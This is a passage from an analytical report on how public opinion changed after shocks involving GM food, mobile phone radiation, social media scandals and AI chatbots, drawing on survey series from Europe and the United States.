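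Gaskell and colleagues raise two further possibilities. The European Union's moratorium on approving new GM crops may have made people ask why it was needed if there was no problem, and years of controversy may have left a stigma. Either could produce a lasting change without new shocks, but the surveys don't test them directly. Gaskell and colleagues also suggest that Europeans resented a World Trade Organization ruling against Europe, but that ruling came in 2006, after the interviews, so it cannot explain the 2005 results.

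No single explanation accounts for both why European support for GM food fell and why it stayed low. Most likely, food scares and distrust started the fall, and support stayed low because GM food offered shoppers too little to make them reconsider. Japanese support for restarting nuclear reactors rose when energy prices did, but Europeans never had a comparable reason to return to GM food.

### The United States after StarLink

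American farmers and food companies adopted GM crops with far less resistance. About 60% of the food products on American shelves contained an engineered crop by 2006, according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *Media Changes Perceptions of Genetically Engineered Crops* (2006). Gaskell and colleagues found that Americans in 2005 saw GM food as much more beneficial and less risky than Europeans did.

The main American shock came in September 2000, when traces of StarLink, a GM maize approved only for animal feed, were found in taco shells and companies recalled their products. *Attitudes About Food and Food-Related Biotechnology* (Runge, Brossard and colleagues, 2017) collects trends in American opinion, but they cannot be used to isolate the shock's effect. The figures on concern that the Genetic Literacy Project quotes from the paper start in 2001, after the recall.

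The share of Americans who were at least somewhat concerned about GM food rose from 61–64% in 2001 to 73–75% in 2012 and 2013, depending on the survey. In 2018, 49% told the Pew Research Center that GM foods were worse for people's health than other foods, 44% thought there was no difference and 5% thought they were better, as Phipps reported. The United States had no national ban on GM food and no general withdrawal by supermarkets, so concern can grow slowly without either.

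Eating GM food for years didn't reassure people either, although Slovic's account of familiarity suggests it might have. Support for compulsory labels was 93% in 2001, 87% in 2008, and 93% again in 2012 and 2013. Many people probably didn't know they were eating GM food, and a technology that people use without noticing may never become familiar in the way that reduces dread.

Use of GM food diverged enormously between the United States and Europe, but public concern rose in both, so use is a poor guide to what people thought. The change in opinion took longer in the United States and had no obvious trigger. SCIMEP's *Public Opinion & Biotechnology* (2016) notes that American news coverage had already shifted from benefits to possible harms in the early 1990s, before most GM foods were on sale.

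### Europe after 2010

European worry about GM food appears to have fallen sharply after 2010. In that year's Eurobarometer on food risks, about two-thirds of people said they were worried about GM organisms in food. In the 2019 survey on food safety, about a quarter named GM ingredients as a concern.

Most of that fall probably comes from a change in the question. In 2010, interviewers went through a list of risks and asked how worried people were about each one, so a person could be worried about everything. In 2019, people first said which topics they had heard of and then chose the ones that concerned them most, which lowers the figure for every topic. Worry about pesticide residues also fell by nearly half between the two surveys, though there is no reason to think Europeans had stopped caring about pesticides.

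The figure for GM food fell more than the one for pesticides, which suggests that GM food had become less prominent among people's worries about food. Such a change in salience could happen without anyone deciding that GM food was safe. Only repeating the old question about whether GM food should be encouraged would show whether opinion had changed too.

Newer techniques make it even harder to choose which question to ask. Gene editing can change a plant's own DNA without adding a gene from another species, and only about a fifth of Europeans had heard of it in 2019. The best early clue to how they might react to it comes from the European Commission's 2010 survey. It asked about apples with a gene from another species and about "cisgenic" apples, which receive genes only from apples or from plants that breeders could cross with them. Support was 55% for the cisgenic apples and 33% for the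 others. Cisgenic apples had majority support in 24 countries, including Austria, where support for GM food was 23%.

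## Mobile phone radiation: lasting worry alongside near-universal use

Many people eat GM food without knowing it, so mobile phones are a better test of whether using a technology reassures people. Phones and masts exchange radio waves, a form of electromagnetic field that can slightly warm the body. Since the early 1990s, some people have feared that these waves also cause cancer, headaches or poor sleep.

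Most research has not supported these fears. *Forschungssynthese der sozialwissenschaftlichen Risikoforschung zu elektromagnetischen Feldern des Bundesamtes für Strahlenschutz* (Cerulli-Harms, Dasch and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of 30 German studies, describes a broad scientific consensus that nobody has demonstrated a health risk from exposure within the recommended limits. Reviews for the World Health Organization (WHO) found no link between phone use and brain cancer in human studies (2024), but some evidence of tumours in heavily exposed rats (2025).

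### The shocks from 1993 to 2020

The first salience shock came in January 1993, when a Florida man told the talk-show host Larry King on American television that a mobile phone had caused his wife's fatal brain tumour. He had already sued the manufacturer, and a court later rejected his claim for lack of scientific evidence.

In Britain, an expert group under Sir William Stewart concluded in 2000 that the balance of evidence showed no harm, but still recommended "a precautionary approach" until more was known (Wiedemann and Schütz, 2005, *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception*). Meanwhile, residents in many countries were fighting plans for masts near homes and schools. Switzerland responded with stricter exposure limits, the Netherlands gave residents a say in where masts went, and Britain opened a public database of their locations.

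In May 2011, the WHO's cancer agency classified these radio waves as "possibly carcinogenic" to humans. According to a paper from the German parliament, the agency saw limited evidence of cancer in studies of people's health, and laboratory experiments supported that evidence poorly or not at all. In spring 2020, rumours spread that the new 5G networks were to blame for the coronavirus, and arsonists attacked dozens of British masts.

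Cerulli-Harms and colleagues find a recurring pattern in which a new technology leads to political decisions, citizens' groups form against it, and governments respond with information campaigns and research. In Germany, the debate moved from mobile phones to power lines in the 2010s and back to phones with 5G. A forecaster should therefore expect repeated small shocks, which could keep concern from fading the way it might after a single accident.

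### European surveys in 2006 and 2010

The European Commission interviewed more than 26,000 people face to face about electromagnetic fields each time it ran the survey, in autumn 2006 and spring 2010. The table combines figures from the two resulting reports, both titled *Electromagnetic Fields* (2007 and 2010).

| Answer | 2006 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Very or fairly concerned about health risks of electromagnetic fields | 48% | 46% |
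| Phone masts affect my health to a large extent | 36% | 33% |
| Phone masts do not affect my health | 18% | 24% |
| Mobile phones affect my health to a large extent | 28% | 26% |
| Mobile phones do not affect my health | 22% | 28% |

Concern eased only slightly, although the share of people who thought their health was unaffected grew by 6 percentage points for both masts and phones. Bulgaria and Romania joined the European Union between the surveys, so the averages cover slightly different populations.

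As with GM food, the average doesn't show large national changes in opposite directions. Concern fell by 18 points in Latvia and by 14 in Denmark and the United Kingdom, but rose by 16 in Spain and from 69% to 81% in Italy. The general question is also an imperfect measure of worry about phones, because only 59% of people in 2010 named mobile phones as a source of electromagnetic fields. Some of the others may have been thinking of power lines.

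An apparent surge before 2006 is much less reliable. The European Commission reported that the share of people in fifteen countries who thought mobile phones affected health rose from 55% in 2002 to 73% in 2006. But the 2002 survey asked only whether phones had an effect, while the 2006 survey let people answer "to some extent", which probably attracted many who were unsure. The largest increase, from 34% to 57%, was for household electrical equipment, which had not been the subject of a comparable scare. However, answers about noise and housing hardly changed, so the new options may not explain the whole rise.

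### A steady level of worry in Germany

Germany has a better series for the 2000s. Hartmann and Belz (2010), in *Ermittlung der Befürchtungen und Ängste der breiten Öffentlichkeit hinsichtlich möglicher Gefahren*, report telephone surveys of about 2,500 people each. The share who said they were worried about electromagnetic fields from mobile communications was 31% in 2003, 30% in 2004, 31% in 2005, 28% in 2006 and 31% in 2009. The newsletter Elektrosmog-Report (2005) gives a figure of 35% for 2001.

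The dip in 2006 only just exceeds sampling error. Hartmann and Belz partly attribute it to the football World Cup, which Germany was hosting during the interviews. Worry about other health risks was lower that year too, which suggests a change in the national mood.

Of the people who were at least slightly worried or felt that the fields affected their health, 68% thought about the risks less than once a month. Concern can evidently last for years even when people rarely think about it.

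### Did the 2011 classification leave a mark?

None of these series can be used to compare opinion before and after May 2011, because the European surveys stopped in 2010 and the German series in 2009. A newer German series on radiation began in 2019, but it uses different questions.

The closest available comparison shows no large, lasting rise in worry. In 2009, 23% of Germans were fairly or strongly worried about electromagnetic fields. In 2024, 21% were uneasy about radiation from masts and 15% about radiation from their own smartphone, according to Häring, Jerković and colleagues (2024), in *Was denkt Deutschland über Strahlung?* ("What does Germany think about radiation?"). These figures count the top two answers on scales of four and five options, so they are only roughly comparable. They also would not show any rise that faded before 2024.

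The effect of the 5G rumours is just as hard to measure. *Bürger sind beim Netzausbau gespalten* (2020), a press release from the digital industry association Bitkom, reported that nearly half of Germans feared masts as a source of radiation, and that nearly half would immediately start a citizens' group if a mast went up near their home. Comparing these figures with the 21% in 2024 is weak evidence that fear more than halved after the rumours died down, because the questions differed. Far fewer than half of Germans would really start a citizens' group, so many of the answers probably expressed a general dislike of masts.

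In interviews and group discussions, Häring and colleagues also saw more division than in their previous study. Some people had become more critical of mobile phone radiation and others more carefree. The groups were too small to show how common either change was, but both could have happened while the national percentage stayed steady.

### Why masts worry people more than phones

On average, people get more exposure from their own phone than from masts, because the phone is much closer to the body. Yet masts cause more worry. When Hartmann and Belz asked the most worried people for the main source of their worry, 41% named masts and 22% named mobile phones.

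The usual explanation is that people choose to buy a phone, get an obvious benefit from it and can end a call whenever they like. A mast transmits all day from a site somebody else chose, and any one resident can easily overlook its benefit to them. These differences in choice, benefit and control match parts of what Slovic called dread. Häring and colleagues also list control over exposure and the balance of costs and benefits among the influences on how Germans see radiation.

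A simpler explanation is that many people in the German interviews wrongly believed that masts exposed them to more radiation than their phones did. Anyone who believes that has good reason to worry more about masts, even if they don't care about choice or control. The surveys cannot separate the two explanations, and people may also be readier to believe that a mast is dangerous because they didn't choose it.

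When asked about their children's exposure, parents worried mainly about the children's phone use and much less about masts, a pattern that neither explanation fully fits. Parents may feel they have little control over how much their children use a phone, or they may think more carefully about exposure when it is their children's.

The gap between masts and phones also narrows when milder answers are counted. In the 2010 European survey, the share of people who saw a large effect on their health was 7 points higher for masts than for phones. Adding those who saw some effect brings the totals to 70% for masts and 67% for phones. A dispute over new masts could still raise the figure for masts without changing the one for phones.

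### Do precautions reassure people?

Governments often hope that precautions will calm the public. Wiedemann and Schütz tested whether they do in October 2003, with 246 students and employees of the University of Innsbruck in Austria. Each person read one of eight randomly assigned short texts about "electrosmog", a popular term for electromagnetic fields. Every text described a public debate about the risks and said that an international radiation protection commission considered the current exposure limits adequate.

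Some participants read nothing about precautions. The rest also read about one of three measures:

- keeping exposure from mobile phones as low as possible
- keeping masts away from places such as schools and hospitals
- Switzerland's limits, which were ten times as strict in places where people spent long periods.

Half of the eight texts also said that some scientists doubted whether current protection was sufficient.

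Participants then rated how threatened they felt on a scale from 1 to 7. People who had read about a precaution felt more threatened than those who hadn't, although the result for keeping exposure low fell just short of statistical significance. The sentence about scientific doubt made no detectable difference. People may see a precaution as a stronger sign of danger than a statement of uncertainty, but Wiedemann and Schütz suggest that the sentence may have been too weak.

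The size of the effect can be worked out from their F statistic, which compares the differences between groups with the differences within them. It was 3.954, with 3 and 238 degrees of freedom, so the share of variation in the ratings that the precautions explained is:

(3 × 3.954) ÷ (3 × 3.954 + 238) = 0.047, or about 5%

Reading about a precaution raised the average rating by about half a standard deviation, a moderate effect, if the three precautions had equal effects and the groups were the same size. But the sample was mostly young, and people gave their ratings straight after reading, so the result doesn't show that a national announcement would have the same effect or that the effect would last.

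In a second experiment, with 84 people in March 2004, participants read a text saying that many local authorities wanted residents involved in choosing sites for masts. The text lowered trust in health protection, again by about half a standard deviation. Participants also felt slightly more threatened, but the difference could have been due to chance. With so few participants, the experiment would have missed a real effect of half a standard deviation more than a third of the time.

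Later results are mixed. *Does precautionary information about electromagnetic fields trigger nocebo responses?* (2018) cites several studies in which precautionary messages raised perceived risk, and one in which people tended to see more risk after reading a brochure about the fields, with or without precautions. The brochure result would fit Mazur's hypothesis.

In *Improving Precautionary Communication in the EMF Field?*, Boehmert, Wiedemann and Croft (2016) failed to reproduce the original effect with more than 1,700 Australians. Making the messages more consistent had no effect. Explaining how well the precautions worked made people see more risk in using a phone without them.

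It is therefore unclear whether precautions raise concern, but there is little evidence here that they lower it. They don't necessarily keep it high, since British concern fell 14 points between 2006 and 2010, years after the Stewart group's advice. A forecaster should not assume that new safeguards will lower concern by the next poll.

### What phone use says about worry

Phone use kept growing while worry stayed level. Hartmann and Belz found that significantly more Germans used a mobile phone in 2009 than in 2006. They put the 2009 figure at 88%, but their separate figures for men (86%) and women (76%) imply about 81%. By April 2020, Germany had 143 million active SIM cards, or 1.7 per inhabitant, according to Bitkom.

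In 2009, 31% of German mobile phone users were worried about electromagnetic fields, compared with 32% of non-users, which suggests that using a phone did not reassure people. Among non-users, 52% said they didn't need a phone, so fear was not the main reason for going without one.

Germans under 25 used their phones more than older people did and were less worried, at about 20% compared with 29% to 37% in the older age groups. Their age is a more likely explanation than their phone use, because young people in the 2010 European survey were also less likely to think that noise, outdoor air or the sun greatly affected their health.

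Worry also had little influence on which phone people bought. Manufacturers publish each model's specific absorption rate, a measure of how much radio energy the body absorbs. In 2009, 33% of Germans knew about this figure, and 18% of those had ever considered it when buying a phone. That is about 6% of the public, compared with the 31% who were worried.

Among people who did not use a cordless home phone, which also emits radio waves, 36% were worried, compared with 30% of those who did. The difference remained significant after Hartmann and Belz allowed for other factors. Worried people could easily keep a phone with a cord, but had no such substitute for a mobile phone. Use is therefore a better guide to concern when people can easily choose an alternative. If people feel they need AI chatbots for work or study, high use is weak evidence that they are unworried.

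## Social media: concern built up by repeated scandals

Opinion of the companies behind social media fell a long way, whereas worry about mobile phone radiation hardly changed for years. In March 2010, the Pew Research Center found that 68% of Americans thought technology companies had a positive effect on the country, nearly as many as thought so of small businesses. By October 2022 the figure was 49%.

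Several events in between suddenly drew public attention to social media. After the November 2016 US election, critics blamed Facebook and Twitter for spreading false news and Russian propaganda. In March 2018, newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent. In autumn 2021, Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, disclosed internal documents, including research on how Instagram affected teenage girls. A debate about social media and teenagers' mental health grew from 2023, and in December 2025 Australia barred under-16s from holding accounts.

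### The main survey series

The table gives the percentage of American adults who chose each answer.

| Year | Positive view of the internet industry (Gallup) | Technology companies have a positive effect (Pew) | Government should regulate them more (Pew) | Social media has a mostly negative effect (Pew) | Confidence in large technology companies (Gallup) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 60 | 71 (phone) | – | – | – |
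| 2016 | 53 | – | – | – | – |
| 2017 | 59 | – | – | – | – |
| 2018 | 45 | – | 51 | – | – |
| 2019 | 43 | 50 (phone), 58 (online) | – | – | – |
| 2020 | 49 | – | 47 | 64 | 32 |
| 2021 | 35 | 52 (online) | 56 | – | 29 |
| 2022 | 36 | 49 (online) | 44 | – | 26 |
| 2023 | 36 | – | – | – | 26 |
| 2024 | 36 | – | 51 | 64 | 27 |
| 2025 | – | – | – | – | 24 |
| 2026 | – | – | – | – | 20 |

About 500 people rate the internet industry in Gallup's poll each August. The term "internet industry" also covers online shops and other businesses, so the ratings are only a rough guide to opinion of social media. The confidence figures come from polls each June, most recently of 1,001 people in Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026). The latest figures in the two middle columns, on regulation and on social media's effect, come from a survey of 10,133 people in February 2024 (Pew Research Center, 2024).

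In 2019, Pew asked about the effect of technology companies in two surveys about a week apart. The positive share was 50% among 752 people questioned by telephone and 58% online (Pew Research Center, 2021). Most of the gap comes from the 17% on the telephone who said the effect was mixed or neutral or gave no opinion. Among people who chose a side, the positive share was 60% by telephone and 59% online. The telephone figure had fallen 21 points from 71% in 2015, but comparing that 71% with the 2019 online figure would show a fall of only 13 points. The later online surveys had about 5,100 respondents each.

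### Which scandals are visible?

Positive views in Gallup's internet series went from 53% before the 2016 election to 59% the following August, a rise within sampling error. But Facebook did not disclose until September 2017 that Russians had bought political advertisements on its site, so any reaction to that news would not appear until the 2018 figure.

Positive views of the internet industry fell from 59% to 45% between August 2017 and August 2018, the period in which the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke. Gallup found that positive views of farming and of restaurants also fell by 14 points, though neither had suffered a comparable scandal. Across the 24 other sectors on Gallup's list, positive ratings fell by an average of 6 points. If the internet industry would otherwise have followed that average, about 8 points of its fall were specific to it. The margin of error is about 7 points,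 and those 8 points include any effect of the Russian advertisements as well as Cambridge Analytica.

The fall also looks larger because Gallup and Knight's *Techlash*, a 2020 report on growing concern about technology companies, measured it from 2015, when positive views reached a record 60%. Positive views had averaged 50% from 2001 to 2014, so the readings of 43% to 49% between 2018 and 2020 were only a little below that.

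The internet industry's second fall of 14 points, from 49% to 35%, came between August 2020 and August 2021. The other sectors again lost an average of 6 points. This time the internet industry reached a new low, and three years later it had regained only one point, so 93% of the drop remained. Interviews for the 2021 poll ended on 17 August, before Haugen's disclosures, so her documents cannot have caused this drop, the largest lasting one in the series.

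A more likely cause is the dispute over how platforms treated conservatives, which peaked in January 2021 when Facebook and Twitter suspended Donald Trump's accounts. In a separate Gallup poll in early 2021, 34% of Americans had a positive view of companies "such as Amazon, Facebook and Google", down from 46% in August 2019. According to The Hill's *Views of big tech firms worsen over past 18 months*, positive views fell from 43% to 20% among Republicans and from 43% to 33% among independents, but stayed at 49% among Democrats. The suspensions are a plausible cause, but their effect can't be isolated because the pandemic and the 2020 election campaign also took place between the two polls.

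These series show no clear effect from Haugen's disclosures. Positive views of the internet industry were 35% before them and 36% the next August. Confidence in large technology companies slipped from 29% to 26%, which is within sampling error. The share of Americans who wanted more regulation fell from 56% in April 2021 to 44% a year later. Opinion may have shifted in late 2021 and recovered by spring without being recorded, because none of these pollsters published a reading in the weeks after the disclosures.

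That fall in support for regulation also erased, within a year, the whole 9-point rise between June 2020 and April 2021. By February 2024 support was back at 51%, the same as in June 2018, a few months after Cambridge Analytica. A forecaster who assumed in 2021 that support would stay at its peak would have been off by 12 points the following year.

Gallup's internet series has two drops with a plateau after each, so the record fits neither a steady decline nor a separate drop after each scandal. Roughly half of the total fall was part of a wider loss of faith in business. Between 2017 and 2024 the internet industry lost 23 points, while the average for all sectors fell from 49% to 37%, according to Gallup's *Farming, Computer, Restaurant Industries Lead U.S. Ratings*. The share of Americans who thought social media sites probably censor political views did rise steadily, from 72% in 2018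 to 73% in 2020, 77% in 2022 and 83% in 2024.

### Republicans and Democrats turned at different times

Supporters of both parties came to view technology companies less favorably between 2015 and 2019. In Pew's telephone polls, the share who said these companies had a positive effect fell from 72% to 44% among Republicans and from 74% to 54% among Democrats (UPI, 2019). Pew Research Center's *Anti-corporate sentiment in U.S. is now widespread in both parties* reports that in the 2019 online survey the share was 58% in both parties. By October 2022 it had fallen to 40% among Republicans but was still 58% among Democrats.

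Confidence in Big Tech has changed more sharply within parties than in Gallup's overall figures, which show a gradual decline. Republican confidence fell from 35% in 2020 to 17% in 2021, according to Blaze Media's *Gallup poll shows decline in Republicans' confidence in Big Tech, big business*. Overall confidence fell by only 3 points that year, so it must have risen slightly among everyone else. By June 2026, confidence was back up to 29% among Republicans, but it was 13% among Democrats. If Republicans made up a little over a quarter of each sample, confidence among all other Americans fell from about 33% in 2021 to about 17% in 2026.

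Some of the Republican recovery may have little to do with technology. Gallup found that people tend to rate industries more highly when their own party holds the presidency. In 2025, after Trump's return to office, the average rating across all industries rose nine points among Republicans and fell six among Democrats.

Public opinion can stay the same overall while groups move in opposite directions. Anderson (2024), in *Americans' Views of Technology Companies*, reports that in both July 2020 and February 2024, 64% of adults thought social media had a mostly negative effect on the country. Over that period the share fell from 78% to 71% among Republicans and rose from 53% to 59% among Democrats, narrowing the party gap from 25 points to 12. Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in October 2022 may have reassured some Republicans and alarmed some Democrats, but the survey did not cover people's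 reasons.

Other questions give a better idea of what each side objected to. In 2024, 71% of Republicans thought the big technology companies favoured liberals over conservatives. Half of Democrats thought the companies treated both alike, although the share who saw a bias towards conservatives had grown from 16% in 2018 to 25%. Democrats had also become keener on regulation. The share who wanted more of it rose from 46% in 2020 to 60% in 2024, while the share of Republicans went from 48% to 45%.

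Pew Research Center's *64% of Americans say social media have a mostly negative effect* (2020) found that misinformation, hate and harassment were among the main reasons critics gave. People with those complaints probably want platforms to remove more posts, while people who complain of censorship want them to remove fewer. Both groups can answer that social media is bad for the country and that the government should regulate the companies more. Forecasting the share of people who give either answer is therefore little help in predicting support for a particular law.

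Democrats' and Republicans' complaints have also begun to overlap. The share of Democrats who thought platforms probably censor political views rose from 62% in 2018 to 74% in 2024. The share of Democrats who thought social media companies had too much political power rose from 63% in 2020 to 74% in 2024.

### Promises to quit

The Cambridge Analytica scandal set off a campaign urging people to delete Facebook. But in a Pew Research Center survey a few months later, 74% of Americans said the major technology companies' products had been more good than bad for them personally, and 63% said the same about society.

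Research on other privacy disputes gives some reason to distrust promises to leave. In *Surprised, Shocked, Worried* (2022), participants used a tool that showed them what Facebook had collected about them from other companies. Afterwards, 81% said they were more likely to tighten their privacy settings, and 88% to look for information about them. Only some said they would delete Facebook. Participants stated these intentions just after an unpleasant surprise. They were also answering a question about change, and Graham and Coppock found that such questions exaggerate change.

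*How Do Terms of Service Influence Social Media User Dynamics* (2026) tracked whether users who announced that they were leaving a platform after a change to its terms of service went on posting. Most either posted less for a while or soon resumed. About three-quarters of the posts about leaving came from creators, such as artists, who had been the most anxious about the change. Posting is an incomplete measure of whether people left, since someone can stop posting and keep reading, or post on two platforms at once. The proportion who stayed also may not apply to Cambridge Analytica, which involved a different kind of grievance.

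Social media as a whole has kept its users. In 2026, 85% of Americans aged 12 and over used it, according to an Edison Research survey reported by Media Confidential (2026). That figure would include anyone who had left Facebook for another platform or who used it less.

People also rate social media's effect on their own lives much less negatively than its effect on the country. In YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), a survey of 2,177 adult citizens, 35% said social media had affected their own life positively and 30% said negatively. In Pew's 2024 survey, 10% said its effect on the country was mostly positive and 64% said it was mostly negative.

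### Support for age limits up to 2026

Age limits have more support than almost any other proposal about social media, and Pew has asked about some of them twice. The 2026 survey of 9,750 adults ran from 26 May to 1 June (Pew Research Center, 2026).

| Companies should… | | Support | Oppose | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Require parents' consent for minors' accounts | 2023 | 81% | 7% | 12% |
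| | 2026 | 85% | 7% | 8% |
| Verify users' ages | 2023 | 71% | 11% | 18% |
| | 2026 | 78% | 10% | 12% |
| Limit minors' time on the sites | 2023 | 69% | 13% | 17% |
| | 2026 | 78% | 10% | 12% |

Support for all three rose, but opposition hardly changed, so most of the net gain came from a fall in the share who were undecided. Among people with an opinion, support for parental consent was 92% in both years, and support for age checks rose from 87% to 89%. The mental-health debate seems to have persuaded more undecided people than opponents.

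A complete ban for under-16s is less popular. Gottfried and Anderson (2026), in *Majority of Americans support banning social media for kids under 16*, report that 56% of Americans in a Pew survey supported a ban, 21% opposed it and 23% were unsure. Support was 59% among Republicans, 54% among Democrats and 65% among parents of children under 18. A Fox News poll in December 2025, a week after Australia's ban began, found wider support among voters, including 73% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats. Support among parents was 64%, close to Pew's 65%, but 36% of parents were opposed, compared with 17% in Pew's survey. People who are unsure about a ban may lean against it when they have to choose.

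These polls cannot show whether Australia's law changed American opinion, because they all came after it and no earlier poll asked the same questions. Support for a ban also does not mean support for government control in general. In Change Research's *Where Americans Stand on Social Media Regulation*, a survey of 1,991 adults in November and December 2025, 56% opposed a government role in overseeing or regulating the major platforms and 32% supported one.

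Opinion could still shift as people see how well bans work. Months after Australia's ban began, roughly 70% of the teenagers it covered still had access to social media, according to EMARKETER's *Parents lead the push to keep kids off social media*. That could persuade the public that bans are useless, or that they need stricter enforcement.

### Is this another technology panic?

The psychologist Amy Orben has described a "Sisyphean cycle of technology panics". A new technology becomes popular, and adults start to worry about its effects on young people. Politicians turn to scientists for answers, but the scientists begin almost from scratch because they have no general theory to apply. Before they reach a conclusion, a newer technology arrives and the worry moves to that. *Psychology needs to get tired of winning* quotes Orben's warning that psychologists increasingly help to drive these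 cycles and should ask whether their work does more good than harm.

Critics such as the psychologist Jonathan Haidt reply that social media is different because teenagers' mental health worsened in many countries as smartphones spread. The present worry is not necessarily mistaken just because earlier generations worried needlessly about novels or radio. A forecaster of opinion does not have to settle that dispute, because whether a fear is justified does not determine how long it lasts. The forecaster needs to judge whether people will actually move on from the worry.

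*What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* gives a reason why concern about social media might decline. Complaints that a technology corrupts the young tend to be about new technologies (nobody now complains about the printing press), and people who grew up with a technology are less likely to believe them. If this is right, concern about social media should decline gradually as its first young users replace older adults, which would take decades.

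Pew's 2026 figures partly fit that account. Among people with an opinion on the under-16 ban, 67% of adults under 30 supported it, compared with 72% to 77% in the older age groups. But the youngest adults have also been subject to such rules more recently than older adults, which could explain the difference equally well. And 67% is still a large majority for a group that mostly grew up with social media.

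People were still worried about social media in 2026. Support for all three age rules that Pew asked about was higher than in 2023, even though AI chatbots had by then become the newest technology for parents to worry about.

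## AI since 2021: what surveys show after each shock

On the Pew Research Center's main question about AI, American concern has risen sharply only once, between December 2022 and August 2023. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, give the full series:

| Feeling about AI in daily life | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
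| Mainly concerned | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Both equally | 45% | 46% | 36% | 38% | 38% | 37% |
| Mainly excited | 18% | 15% | 10% | 11% | 10% | 9% |

In 2024, 93% of the 14-point rise from the 2022 level remained. The share was 86% in 2025 and 100% in June 2026, which supports the earlier reading of this series as a step.

The cause of the step is less clear. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, but concern had barely changed when Pew measured it in December. It rose over the next eight months, a period that included the release of GPT-4, a more capable model, in March 2023 and a public statement in May by senior AI figures about the risk of human extinction. Pew's data can only tie the rise to this period, although people often attribute it to ChatGPT.

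A second American survey series also turned negative, over a longer interval. Research!America (2026), a group that campaigns for medical research, asks people to choose between saying that AI presents significant risks and saying that it has tremendous potential. From 2020 to 2026, the share choosing risks rose from about 33% to 49%, and the share choosing potential fell from about 52% to 43%. The "not sure" group shrank by about 7 points, so part of the rise in the share choosing risks may come from people who had no opinion in 2020.

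### Younger and older adults

Pew's overall result has been flat since 2023, but opinion within age groups has changed a lot. The table shows the percentage of each group who were more concerned than excited about AI.

| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| 30–49 | 34 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 |
| 50–64 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
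| 65 and over | 43 | 45 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |

All four age groups rose by 13 to 16 points between 2022 and 2023, then diverged. By 2026 the retained share was 200% among adults under 30, 121% among those aged 30 to 49, 25% among those aged 50 to 64, and 88% among those 65 and over. The national step therefore combined continued growth in the youngest group, fading among those aged 50 to 64, and something close to a step in the other two. If each survey had 500 people in an age group, the margin of error on a change would be about 6 points before weighting. The 13-point rise among the youngest since 2023 and the 12-point fall among those aged 50 to 64 are both well outside that margin.

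These surveys are repeated cross-sections, so the under-30 group changes as people age. By 2026, people who were 13 to 17 in 2021 made up five of its twelve years of age. This turnover alone cannot explain the rise, so many young adults must have changed their minds. If the people who were 18 to 24 in 2021 were still at 31%, about 89% of the newcomers would have to be more concerned than excited to bring the group to 55%.

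Gallup found a similar pattern with a different question. The share of adults under 30 who thought AI did more harm than good was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. Among all adults, it was 40% in 2023 and 39% in 2026. If under-30s are about a fifth of adults, the share among older adults must have fallen by 5 or 6 points while the share among under-30s rose by 17.

Worry about jobs is the most likely reason concern rose among young adults. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of under-30s who told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73%. It rose 8 points among those aged 30 to 49, 5 points among those 65 and over, and 3 points among those aged 50 to 64. Changes in concern over the same two years followed the same order, with a rise of 16 points among under-30s, a rise of 4 points among those aged 30 to 49, no change among those 65 and over, and a fall of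 9 points among those aged 50 to 64. Four groups are too few to prove a link, and job fears cannot be the whole explanation, because the 50-to-64 group became less concerned even as the share expecting fewer jobs rose slightly.

Whether young people are the most worried depends on the question. Adults 65 and over are still the most concerned group in Pew's series. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 35% of Generation Z (born from 1997 to 2008) said they were "very" concerned about AI, compared with 39% of baby boomers (born from 1946 to 1964). But 81% of Generation Z expected fewer job opportunities, compared with 66% of baby boomers. A forecaster who expects a shock to affect young people most should choose a question about jobs or harm.

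### Before and after ChatGPT

Several research teams surveyed people about AI before and after ChatGPT's release. Their results are mixed, partly because they measured different attitudes.

In Switzerland, researchers surveyed representative samples of 1,514 people before ChatGPT's launch and 1,488 after it. The share who found using AI in various decisions "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% to 30%, and the share who wanted humans alone to decide rose from 18% to 26%. Both changes are well beyond the sampling error of about 3 points. Differences by education, language and gender also widened. As with any two-wave comparison, causes other than ChatGPT may have contributed.

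The American comparison that Stony Brook University described has a further problem, because its researchers changed survey platforms between the 2021 and 2023 waves, the same interval in which ChatGPT was released. Google closed its survey service in late 2022, so Jason Jones and Steven Skiena recruited the second sample through Prolific. They asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a computer system able to perform any intellectual task that a human can. People in 2023 were more convinced than people in 2021 that AGI was achievable, and more strongly against giving it the same rights as a human. Opinion on whether anyone should build it did not change significantly and stayed weakly favourable, but with about 500 people per wave, the surveys could easily have missed a 5-point change in support.

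YouGov (2023) has asked Britons since 2016 to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. Five percent picked robots or AI in 2016, 7% in February 2022 and 17% about 15 months later, soon after the extinction statement. AI was the only cause on the list to gain, and the share who expected extinction within their own lifetime did not rise, so a general rise in pessimism is unlikely to explain the change.

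Support for government contingency plans against AI threats rose even more, from 27% in 2016 to 44% in 2022 and 64% in 2023. Before ChatGPT, it had been growing by about 3 points a year. At that rate, it would have risen about 4 points in the 15 months to mid-2023, leaving about 16 points of the 20-point rise to be explained by events in that period. This is better evidence of a shock than two readings alone would be, but it still can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of the statement.

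*The next media fueled moral technology panic*, the Dutch study mentioned earlier, followed the same people during 2023 and found much less alarm. It collected 2,056 articles about ChatGPT from eleven Dutch news outlets between January and October. A language model classified each sentence that mentioned ChatGPT as positive, neutral or negative, and agreed well with a human coder on 100 test sentences. Each article's score was the share of positive sentences minus the share of negative ones. The study then combined these scores with each person's self-reported news use.

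People learned about ChatGPT quickly, but neither the news coverage nor the survey respondents showed clear signs of a moral panic. Exposure to the coverage had no effect on how people judged ChatGPT's impact on society. This is evidence against Mazur's hypothesis that more coverage raises opposition whatever its tone, but it is not decisive. The study measured views of social impact rather than opposition, its first survey came after the launch, and people who read no articles may have heard the same news from friends.

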